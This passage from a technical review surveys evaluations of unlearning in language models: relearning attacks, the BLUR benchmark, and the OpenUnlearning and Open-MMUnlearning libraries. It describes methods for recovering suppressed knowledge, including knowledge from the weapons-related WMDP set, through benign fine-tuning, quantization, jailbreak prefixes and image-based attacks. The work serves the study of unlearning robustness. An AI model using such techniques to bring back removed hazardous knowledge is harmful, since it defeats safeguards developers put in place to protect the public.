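| Fine-tuning RMU on 10 ordinary biology texts | Almost nothing about the test questions | Survives |
| Pruning the RMU model | Nothing, because it only deletes weights | Survives |
| 4-bit rounding of MUSE models | Nothing | Survives, where it occurred |
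| Held-out facts from pretraining | Possibly quiz habits and related clues | Survives, most securely on Years |

Rounding comes closest to meeting every part of the objection because it adds no data and because the MUSE experiments used written passages and a retrained model for comparison. However, later researchers couldn't always reproduce the effect.

The attacks on RMU mostly rely on letter scores, so the format objection applies to them. It limits what they can prove. A model that picks the right letter for 62% of 1,273 questions after reading ten unrelated texts must have information about the answers from somewhere, and its weights are the only plausible place. Whether someone could get useful written instructions out of it is a separate question that the letter score doesn't settle. For NPO, where recovery was much less visible in the answer text, that question matters more. (Feng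 and colleagues themselves treat fine-tuning on five retain examples as fairly strong evidence against RMU. The score they quote, 62.4%, in fact came from five examples of the forget set, but ten from the retain set did almost as well.)

The held-out test comes closer to minimal injection than most tests, but its training could still help a model that never knew the facts. People wrote the questions in MMLU and WMDP, and training on 628 of them might teach such a model that the longest option is often correct. The options in Years are just four dates. The birthday questions have the same format, and on those the same attack taught a model that didn't know the birthdays almost nothing. A model could still sometimes work out an answer in Years from related facts. For example, a model that remembers that Franco died in 1975 can probably date the start of Juan Carlos's reign. Such clues seem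 unlikely to account for most of the recovery.

The test can also recover little knowledge when the facts are about the real world. Singh and colleagues unlearned facts on five topics with their own method, then fine-tuned the model on two of the topics. It correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Those nine correct answers include any that the fine-tuning taught the model, so it can't have taught much in this case.

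Later researchers have tightened relearning tests along similar lines. *BLUR* (2025) supplies loosely related text for the attacker to train on. *Open-MMUnlearning* keeps the tested questions out of the relearning data, and doesn't treat a high score after unlimited retraining as enough to show that knowledge remained. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) deals with the opposite error, which is to conclude that a model has forgotten when it resists relearning only because unlearning has wrecked it. It measures how much a model's internal structure has changed on general text as well as on the forgotten subject. RMU changed the model mainly on the forgotten subject, and the model regained 27 points of accuracy after a modest relearning attack.

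## BLUR: a benchmark that ships data for relearning

The result of a relearning attack can depend heavily on the text used for training. BLUR, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, supplies this text for three earlier benchmarks. It builds on an attack that Hu and colleagues published in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, which first appeared in 2024, before the held-out test by Deeb and Roger.

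### The benign relearning attack

The attacker in this paper can fine-tune the unlearned model, by downloading the weights or through a fine-tuning service, but doesn't have the target model or the full forget set. The fine-tuning text can be related to the test questions but must not answer them. Hu and colleagues point out that the earlier fine-tuning attack on the Harry Potter model broke this rule, because the first three books answer some of the questions directly. They tried two sources of text: a part of the forget set that leaves out the tested facts, and public information on a related subject.

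On TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten authors, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mention only one book by each author and asked it to name the others. When asked for a second book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan". After 48 steps, it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", which looks like a garbled version of "Promise by the Seine", the book mentioned in the fine-tuning text.

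The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on models that had undergone only a little unlearning. On a model with 30 steps of unlearning, it succeeded 40% of the time after 30 relearning steps and 20% after 60. As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to the original Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on TOFU, and it named none of the missing books. The percentages are rough because the test covered only ten authors, but the control result means that the titles came from the unlearned model's weights.

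The first Harry Potter test is less convincing. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the novels and fan discussions, applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method, and then fine-tuned the model on one book without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Success rates again exceeded 70% for lightly unlearned models. But the answer to all ten test questions was Hermione Granger, so a model could pass every time by recovering that one name. The test is also missing from the paper's table of controls.

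A second test used text that a model could hardly guess. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the three main characters. Given the first half of each of 15 short passages, the model reproduced much more of the original wording than before relearning, especially if it had unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Fine-tuning on the same facts barely changed the overlap with the original text for a Llama-2 model that had never memorized the paragraphs (0.145 before and 0.141 after).

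For WMDP, the relearning text consisted of general paragraphs based on public articles, and a language model filtered out any that contained answers. GPT-4 rated written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. Models unlearned with LoRA averaged 1.0 to 1.7 before relearning and 5.1 to 5.2 after it, compared with 5.9 for the original model.

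Some of that gain could be fluency, since the unlearned models often wrote gibberish and a judge may reward readable text. A multiple-choice test of the gradient ascent model is better evidence:

| Relearning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

The original Zephyr scored 51.8%, so the English text undid most of the forgetting. Because WMDP has no retrained model, the filter is the only protection against text that teaches the answers.

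Relearning raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, but its score for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers still repeated a single token. When, before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues zeroed out the layer that RMU had corrupted, the written score rose to 4.84, while accuracy reached only 40.3%. This is an early example of a problem Feng and colleagues later described, in which the amount of recovery depends on the answer format.

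### Why training on one name can bring back another

Most forgetting methods in the paper lower the probability of each token in a forget text separately. Hu and colleagues suspected that this hides the text without removing the associations between its parts. If fine-tuning restores the first part, the model may then recover the second.

They tested this on lists of first names. Llama-2-7B memorized the lists, and the forget set contained men's names, with the pair "Anthony Mark" repeated at several places. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark", and gave it 100 prompts that ended in "Anthony". The table shows how often it continued with "Mark":

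| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The probability of "Mark" rose along with that of "Anthony", even though no training text contained "Mark". A model that had never memorized the lists produced the pair 0% of the time after the same fine-tuning. Recovery depended on the strength of the original association, since a pair that appeared once was never recovered.

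In a variation, English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, while a list of women's names recovered it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish each recovered it 9% of the time. The theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* is consistent with these results, but it covers only methods that adjust token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, so it doesn't explain what happens with RMU.

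### Forget and retain questions that are too different

*BLUR* followed in June 2025. Some copies carry the name RUBY, apparently an earlier title. All four researchers behind the attack worked on it, along with Thaker and Kale, who had helped write the earlier critique of TOFU and WMDP. The team didn't propose a forgetting method, so it had none of its own to favor when scoring the others.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks make unlearning look better than it is because their forget and retain sets have so little in common. WMDP, for example, tests forgetting with questions about weapons-related science and utility with a general exam, so a method can do well on both by telling the two kinds of question apart. Real questions are harder to sort. Someone who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines wants ordinary medical advice about a drug whose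 active ingredient is also a potential weapon.

This criticism applies more to WMDP than to MUSE or RWKU. MUSE's retain set is a fan wiki about the characters in the forgotten novels, and RWKU asks about subjects linked to each forgotten person. BLUR doesn't cover MUSE. For RWKU, it replaces the linked questions with questions on unrelated subjects such as car brands, because an unlearning method might reasonably affect answers to the linked questions. BLUR's retain questions can therefore be even less like the forget questions than RWKU's were, and the overlap comes from putting both kinds in the same prompt.

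*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of overlap, in which forget and retain documents share some facts. A model retrained on the retain documents would still know those facts, so an unlearned model should too. This overlap seems closer to the Botox problem than two unrelated questions in a row are.

### What the combined questions showed

Most of BLUR's new questions combine a forget question with a retain question, as Thaker and colleagues had done on TOFU. One asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, from another fantasy series, is called. BLUR has 400 such pairs for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter, 1,210 for WMDP and 1,702 for RWKU. The WMDP questions cover biology and chemistry, but the tested models had unlearned texts on biology and cybersecurity, so the chemistry questions test knowledge that nobody had tried to remove.

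Hu and colleagues scored gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a KL term, and SCRUB. They took the original model's answer to each retain question and measured how much of its wording appeared in the unlearned model's answer. Each cell gives the score for the retain question alone, then for the combined question:

| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
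| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| NPO + KL | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.11 |

Nearly every score fell sharply, and outside TOFU the drop was more than half. But the results table has no score for the original model on the combined questions, and a model that answers two questions at once will naturally word its answers differently. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later used BLUR's combined questions in their WMDP experiments, and the original model scored only 0.24.

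On WMDP, the original model would score 1 on a retain question alone, because answers are scored against its own. Gradient ascent therefore keeps 23% of the original model's score on single questions and, if the two papers' scores are comparable, 24% on combined ones. Of the five methods, only NPO with the KL term keeps a smaller share on combined questions than on single ones, so much of the reported drop may come from the combined format.

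Other tests by Ling and colleagues use a cleaner measure and support BLUR's underlying concern. They put a WMDP example before an ordinary multiple-choice question from MMLU and scored only the MMLU answer. Accuracy with RMU fell from 56.4% to 29.4%. Accuracy with their own method fell from 56.6% to 43.0% on the same prompts, so the format can't explain all of RMU's loss.

BLUR also has 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings* and can't be split into a forget half and a retain half. A language model scored more than 80% of the unlearned models' answers below 3 out of 5 on Tolkien's books. One answer that only repeated the question got full marks for forgetting. The original Llama-2 wasn't strong on Tolkien either (in one example it wrote that the One Ring is not a physical object), so it is hard to tell how much knowledge of Tolkien the models lost through unlearning.

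### Whether simple methods beat newer ones

The abstract reports that simple approaches did better on average than more recent methods, which is true of the combined scores. Gradient ascent with the KL term had the highest average, at 0.18, and beat NPO with the KL term on all four datasets. But it also had the highest average on the retain questions alone, so combining the questions didn't change which method ranked first.

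It also forgot less than NPO with the KL term. On all four datasets, its answers to forget questions stayed closer to the original model's, with an overlap of 0.16 on WMDP compared with 0.08. SCRUB, which did best on the combined questions for WMDP and RWKU, forgot least on both. A method that changes a model less will usually score better on utility, so these results don't show that the simple methods are better at unlearning. To test that, Hu and colleagues would have had to tune every method to the same level of forgetting.

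Combining the questions did change one average noticeably. Plain gradient ascent moved from last place to second, mostly because its score on TOFU barely fell. Its lead over the next two methods was within 0.003, which is too small to mean much.

The ranking changed more clearly in a test adapted from Thaker and colleagues, who had added "SARS-CoV-2" to MMLU questions as a wrong answer. BLUR draws the added terms from a list. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0%, above that of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, to 49.7%, below all three. Accuracy for the other methods hardly changed or improved slightly, possibly because unlearning had trained the models to avoid such terms. The result matters to developers who choose RMU for its MMLU score, though Thaker and colleagues had already found the weakness.

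### Relearning text at three levels of relevance

BLUR's main addition is a set of relearning texts for Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. Language models wrote all of them except the Lorem Ipsum, which is meaningless filler text.

| Relevance | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Description of the main character | Background text from the earlier attack | Films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten people |
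| Medium | Wizards and magic in general | College biology | Popular car brands |
| Low | 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum | The same | The same |

BLUR has no relearning text for TOFU because Hu and colleagues found it hard to define levels of relevance for invented people. This is unfortunate because TOFU is the only one of the four benchmarks with a readily available retrained model, which could have been used to measure how much a model learns from the text itself.

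They fine-tuned three unlearned models on each text and measured how much of the original model's answers to the forget questions came back:

| Dataset and method | Unlearned | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
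| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Relearning on more relevant text generally recovered more of the forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score in every case, but relearning on Lorem Ipsum lowered the RWKU score for all three methods. After relearning on the highly relevant text, the method with the lowest score on each dataset was the same as before. After relearning on either of the other two texts, SCRUB went from the lowest score on Harry Potter to the highest. Scores usually rose most for the methods that had forgotten the most.

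A model's score can rise without it recovering any facts, because a model that starts writing normal sentences again will share more words with the original answers even if it has the facts wrong. On WMDP, the unlearned models' answers were often barely coherent. After gradient ascent, their answers to forget questions had a perplexity of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers. Perplexity is higher when the original model assigns a text a lower probability.

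The texts are not supposed to answer any test question, but at least one does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reproduces the high-relevance Harry Potter text along with ten of the 200 questions, and the text answers two of them by giving Harry's birthday and mentioning the device that Dumbledore left to Ron. Some of the largest gains in the table may therefore come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

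### Topic or sentence structure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also questions whether relevance explains the results. BLUR trains for a set number of passes through each text, so longer texts give the model more updates. The paper reran the tests with the same number of training steps for every text for a dataset, and recorded the best score during training. Most of the advantage of highly relevant text disappeared, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well.

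The paper's alternative explanation is that sentence structure matters more than topic. It measures structural similarity as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. In an experiment on TOFU, models had to forget the full names of ten authors. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of *different* authors, in the same wording as the test questions. The set with matching wording consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. With gradient ascent, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to block recovery from the questions about the same authors, but a few updates on the matching questions still brought names back.

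The same fine-tuning, with either set, never produced the names in a retrained model. This is a better control than BLUR or the original attack had, because the retrained model had already learned the other 190 authors and the style of their biographies.

Unlearning had mostly suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less. Fine-tuning on these phrases restored them, and the model then generated the names after them, much as it had generated "Mark" after "Anthony".

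This explanation works well for TOFU, where many questions share a template, but it explains BLUR less well. The similarity between BLUR's relearning texts and the test questions is 0.18 to 0.23 for all nine combinations, so there is little variation to account for the differences in recovery. The German text in the original attack is also evidence against structure as the main cause, because it recovered nearly as much as the English text even though it presumably looked much less like the English test questions. Topic and structure probably both matter, and which matters more seems to depend on how repetitive the forget set is.

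### What BLUR adds and who has used it

Hu and colleagues released their code, so researchers can run the relearning attack without BLUR, but the benchmark saves them the work of writing the text and lets two groups report scores for the same attack. Its levels of relevance are also useful, because a method that resists relearning from college biology text but not from background text on the forgotten subject protects more against accidental relearning than against attackers. Anyone who trains on the texts should use a fixed number of training steps, remove the questions that the texts answer, and run the same fine-tuning on a retrained model where one exists.

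Few researchers seem to have adopted BLUR so far. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reran the relearning sets, and Ling and colleagues used the combined questions. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes BLUR as evidence that benchmarks need to reflect the ambiguity of real questions. *RepSelect* cites the original attack but fine-tunes on 282 documents of its own, and the library by Dorna and colleagues covers TOFU, MUSE and WMDP but not BLUR. Counting mentions of the name would overstate the benchmark's use, because an unrelated forgetting method is also called BLUR. The "BLURNPO" scores in *BLADE* (2026), for example, belong to that method.

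## OpenUnlearning: one library for methods, metrics and stress tests

BLUR supplies text for relearning attacks, but researchers still have to connect it to their own models, forgetting methods and scoring code. OpenUnlearning, a software library from early 2025, combines all of these and adds three ready-made stress tests: relearning, 4-bit quantization and probing. Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's creators, used the stress tests to assess which metrics of forgetting are reliable. They also ranked eight forgetting methods, but didn't include the unlearned models' stress test results in the ranking.

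### What the library contains

OpenUnlearning combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, so researchers can write a forgetting method once and run it on all three. It replaced TOFU's original code in February 2025 and added WMDP in May, according to the project's code page, locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024). TOFU and MUSE now direct users to it as the officially maintained codebase.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, lists nine forgetting methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, two ways of training a model to say "I don't know", NPO, SimNPO, AltPO, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL takes the target model's predictions for the text to be forgotten, lowers the score of each correct token, and trains the model to match the result. Dorna and colleagues count 13 methods in the NeurIPS version later that year. Other researchers had contributed at least five methods by then.

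The library also has 16 metrics, many of which researchers can apply outside the benchmark that introduced them. For example, they can now compute MUSE's privacy leakage score on TOFU. That score needs a holdout set, which TOFU lacked, so Dorna and colleagues generated more invented authors with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the original dataset. They also fine-tuned newer Llama models on TOFU. An experiment with the smallest, which has a billion parameters, takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of graphics memory.

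OpenUnlearning's ready-made scripts run the TOFU and MUSE baselines at default settings, without tuning, so the shared code makes comparisons easier but not necessarily fair. On the code page, locuslab notes this and asks users to tune their methods before adding results to a community leaderboard.

### Models with a known history

A metric of forgetting should give different scores to models that contain the facts and models that don't. Dorna and colleagues call this *faithfulness*, and they tested it on 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B whose training they controlled. The facts were about the 20 authors in TOFU's 10% forget set.

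Thirty of the models had learned these facts from one of three formats: the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or encyclopedia-style biographies. The other thirty were trained only on the remaining authors, or on those authors plus either wrong answers to the forget questions or biographies of real celebrities. The researchers varied the format so that a metric couldn't score well just by detecting familiar wording. For each format, they used five learning rates and saved each model after five and ten passes through the data.

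A metric's faithfulness is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen informed model above a randomly chosen uninformed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, had an AUC of 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

The two metrics that did best overall both look at the true answer token by token. *Exact memorization* is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the question and all the earlier tokens of the answer. *Extraction strength* is stricter:

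extraction strength = 1 − *k* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *k* is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces all the rest correctly.

The sentence "Petra Holm was born in the northern city of Tromsø" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that knows the birthplace might complete the sentence from the first two words, for an extraction strength of 0.8. A model that doesn't know the birthplace might still predict eight of the ten words, because most of them follow from the question and from grammar, but miss "Tromsø". Its exact memorization would be 0.8, but its extraction strength would be zero because the tester has to supply the whole sentence.

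None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, though. A metric could separate them perfectly and still fail to detect knowledge that a forgetting method had only hidden, so Dorna and colleagues added a second set of grades.

### Relearning as a test of the metric

For these grades, OpenUnlearning produced about 400 unlearned models using eight methods and many settings. It excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. For each metric, it also excluded models whose scores on that metric indicated that they still retained the facts, since nobody would mistake those for successful unlearning.

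They then fine-tuned the remaining models on the whole forget set for one pass. This openly teaches the facts again, which would ruin an ordinary relearning attack, but they gave retrained models the same training for comparison:

relearning grade = (rise in the retrained model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), capped at 1

Suppose a metric gives both models a score of 0.1 before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, the retrained model scores 0.5 and the unlearned model scores 0.9. The metric's grade is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. The metric gets this low grade, rather than the forgetting method, because the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as the retrained model's, which suggests that it probably still held some knowledge the metric had missed.

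The formula has a weakness when a method makes a model forget too much. If the retrained model goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and the unlearned model from 0.1 to 0.5, the grade is again 0.5, even though both models end at the same level. The unlearned model may have had no hidden knowledge, only a lower starting score. Several methods push scores below the retrained model's, so this may partly explain some of the low grades.

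The quantization grade is the unlearned model's score before 4-bit rounding divided by its score afterwards, again capped at 1. A metric that rises from 0.20 to 0.25 gets 0.8. The paper's printed formula, read with the labels it uses for relearning, would divide the other way and never penalize a rise, so this must be the intended reading. Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where Zhang and colleagues had found that rounding restored the most knowledge.

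The probing test was not very informative. It passed the activations at layer 11 of 16 to an output layer trained on the retained authors. The probed models did very badly on every metric. Eleven of the 12 metrics got a grade of 0.99 or 1, but only because the probe extracted almost nothing from any model, so Dorna and colleagues left probing out of the overall grades. The test is also harder than the linear probes in earlier sections, since the output layer has to produce whole answers instead of choosing among a few options.

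### The grades

The overall grade is a harmonic mean, so a metric can't make up for poor faithfulness by never changing.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
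| Word overlap, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability, original answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap, jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
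| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength did best overall. An earlier comparison by Qizhou Wang and colleagues also favored it, but they tested only four metrics and graded them differently. Extraction strength still scored only 0.68 on relearning, and Dorna and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that no metric is truly faithful or robust.

The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, shows why both kinds of grade are necessary. It was the best metric for distinguishing informed models from uninformed ones, but among the worst under relearning. Its relearning grade of 0.43 corresponds to the metric rising 2.3 times as much in the unlearned model as in the retrained one. Many papers that reported success on TOFU relied on forget quality, a statistical test on truth ratios. The grades suggest that some of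 those models kept more knowledge than their scores indicated. They don't prove it, because Dorna and colleagues used a modified truth ratio and didn't grade forget quality itself.

The jailbreak metric begins the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" and then measures word overlap. It was slightly more faithful than plain word overlap but scored lower on quantization and relearning, so adding a simple attack to a metric doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting hidden knowledge.

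All the grades come from one small model and one forget set about invented authors. They may not apply to knowledge learned in pretraining, and they don't cover the multiple-choice accuracy that WMDP uses.

### Ranking eight methods

Dorna and colleagues then scored eight methods on the same task. Their ranking procedure groups the metrics under memorization, privacy and utility and combines the results into a single score. They took it from a 2025 competition in which teams tried to remove sensitive content from a model, held at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks on language processing. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, who wrote up the competition, also built LUME, a benchmark in which models have to unlearn material from novels, biographies and text about real people.

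A higher memorization score in OpenUnlearning means the model has forgotten more. The score is the harmonic mean of four metrics, each subtracted from 1: extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. These four metrics had the highest overall grades. The privacy score uses the four membership inference metrics and is high when the unlearned model behaves like the retrained one. Utility combines TOFU's own utility score with a test of whether answers about the forgotten authors are readable, which catches gibberish that TOFU's score misses.

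The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. The last column leaves out privacy.

| Model or method | Overall | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
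| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", direct training | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first, 0.01 ahead of RMU in second. SimNPO kept all of its utility and forgot roughly as much as the retrained model, while RMU lost a good deal of utility. AltPO, which Dorna and his co-author Mekala had helped develop, tied for fourth.

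None of these scores include the relearning and quantization results. Dorna and colleagues stress-tested hundreds of unlearned models, but they used the results to grade metrics. A method can therefore top the ranking without being shown to survive a relearning attack. The scores do include one mild recovery test, which uses paraphrased versions of TOFU's questions. Dorna and colleagues argue that stress tests suit a final audit before release better than routine scoring, because they need access to the weights and extra computing. That is reasonable for everyday development, but a published ranking of eight finished models is closer to a final audit, and the library already had the code to run the tests. Gupta and colleagues later got models unlearned with SimNPO and RMU to reveal TOFU facts using only misleading prompts.

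### How the order depends on the formula

Leaving out privacy almost reverses the ranking. Gradient difference rises from last to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. Dorna and colleagues publish both rankings and warn that the choice of procedure matters a lot.

The version without privacy is clearly worse, because it has no penalty for forgetting too much. The retrained model's memorization score is only 0.31, since a model that never read about an author can still predict many of the words in an answer. A method that scores 0.97 has made the true answers less likely than ignorance would. Without privacy, six of the eight methods outscore the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal. (The paper's table gives the retrained model 0.58 here, but that is its score with privacy included. Its memorization and utility scores give 0.47.)

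When the ranking includes privacy, the privacy score determines most of the order, because privacy scores range from 0.003 to 0.63 and a harmonic mean depends heavily on the smallest value. The privacy score comes from the four membership inference metrics, which had some of the lowest robustness grades in the same paper. Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on such metrics alone.

The tuning also put some methods at a disadvantage. The researchers chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a real developer would not have. This favored settings that made methods forget too much, which the final ranking penalized. Gradient difference might have ranked much higher with a gentler setting. SimNPO's best tuning score was only 0.49, so it may have come first partly because none of the settings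 tried made it forget more.

OpenUnlearning reports 27 tuning trials for every method, but the settings in its appendix give 27 combinations for only five methods. They give 24 for SimNPO and 20 each for gradient difference and direct "I don't know" training. This shortfall is small and probably matters less than the choice of tuning score. In the slides, Dorna and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as highly variable and heavily dependent on tuning.

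### Open-MMUnlearning: attacks that count toward the score

In October 2026, *Open-MMUnlearning* extended this design to models that process images as well as text. The library has 12 forgetting methods, eight models and five benchmarks. Unlike OpenUnlearning, it includes recovery tests in the methods' scores. It divides them into three groups:

- Attacks on the model: 4-bit quantization, relearning, and linear probes at two layers.
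- Attacks on the input: asking the question without the image, a jailbreak prompt, a different picture of the same subject, a request written inside an image (FigStep), and a slight change to the pixels that the attacker learns on some images and applies to others (SUA).
- Attacks on the output: five kinds of membership inference.

The comparison covers ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of personal profiles with pictures, where each method must forget 10% of the profiles. The overall score is the arithmetic mean of the forgetting, utility and robustness scores. The last column, which is part of the robustness score, shows forgetting after a relearning attack. Higher is better for every score.

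| Model or method | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Retrained model | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.760 |
| Gradient difference | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.772 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| UNDIAL | 0.640 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.722 |
| RMU | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
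| MMUnlearner | 0.632 | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.794 |
| NPO | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| MANU | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.666 |
| KL minimization | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.574 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.997 |
| SMFA | 0.546 | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.806 |

MIP-Editor, which edits only the chains of neurons that seem to carry the forgotten information, tied for first with gradient difference. The paper mainly concludes that methods trade forgetting against utility in different ways, so readers should look at the separate scores. It also warns that gradient ascent's robustness score, the highest, may partly reflect a general loss of the ability to answer questions.

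The target model's score casts more doubt on the ranking. This model has unlearned nothing, yet it outscores three of the ten methods and comes within 0.025 of the winners. Its score differs from the retrained model's by only 0.016. Because the score barely distinguishes a model trained on the profiles from one that wasn't, it is weak evidence of which method removes knowledge best.

One reason is that the target model had learned very little, so there was hardly any knowledge for a method to remove or an attack to recover. It correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten, compared with 12.5% for the retrained model. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions about the same people, the retrained model answered 40.4% correctly and the target model only 27.4%.

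The robustness score also measures the wrong thing. The paper's appendix defines recovery as the improvement in a model's answers after an attack, and recommends comparing it with the improvement in a retrained model. The ranking uses only the level of forgetting after the attack. A model that couldn't answer before the attack and still can't afterwards gets a high score, whether it lacks the knowledge or is broken. After relearning, the target model scores 0.759 and the retrained model 0.760, so this test can't detect even knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

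The probes have the same problem as in the text-only library. They give the target model forgetting scores of 0.993 and 0.996 at the two layers, almost the maximum. For this reason, *Open-MMUnlearning* leaves them out when grading metrics, but it still counts them in the methods' robustness scores.

The ranking again depends on the formula used to combine the scores. OpenUnlearning's harmonic mean of the three published scores would keep MIP-Editor first but drop gradient difference to fifth. Leaving out robustness would put gradient difference first, UNDIAL second and MIP-Editor third, with little change among the rest, so the attacks had only a modest effect on the ranking. Tuning was also less even than in the text-only comparison. Gradient ascent and MANU, a method that deletes neurons, got three settings each, while four other methods got 27.

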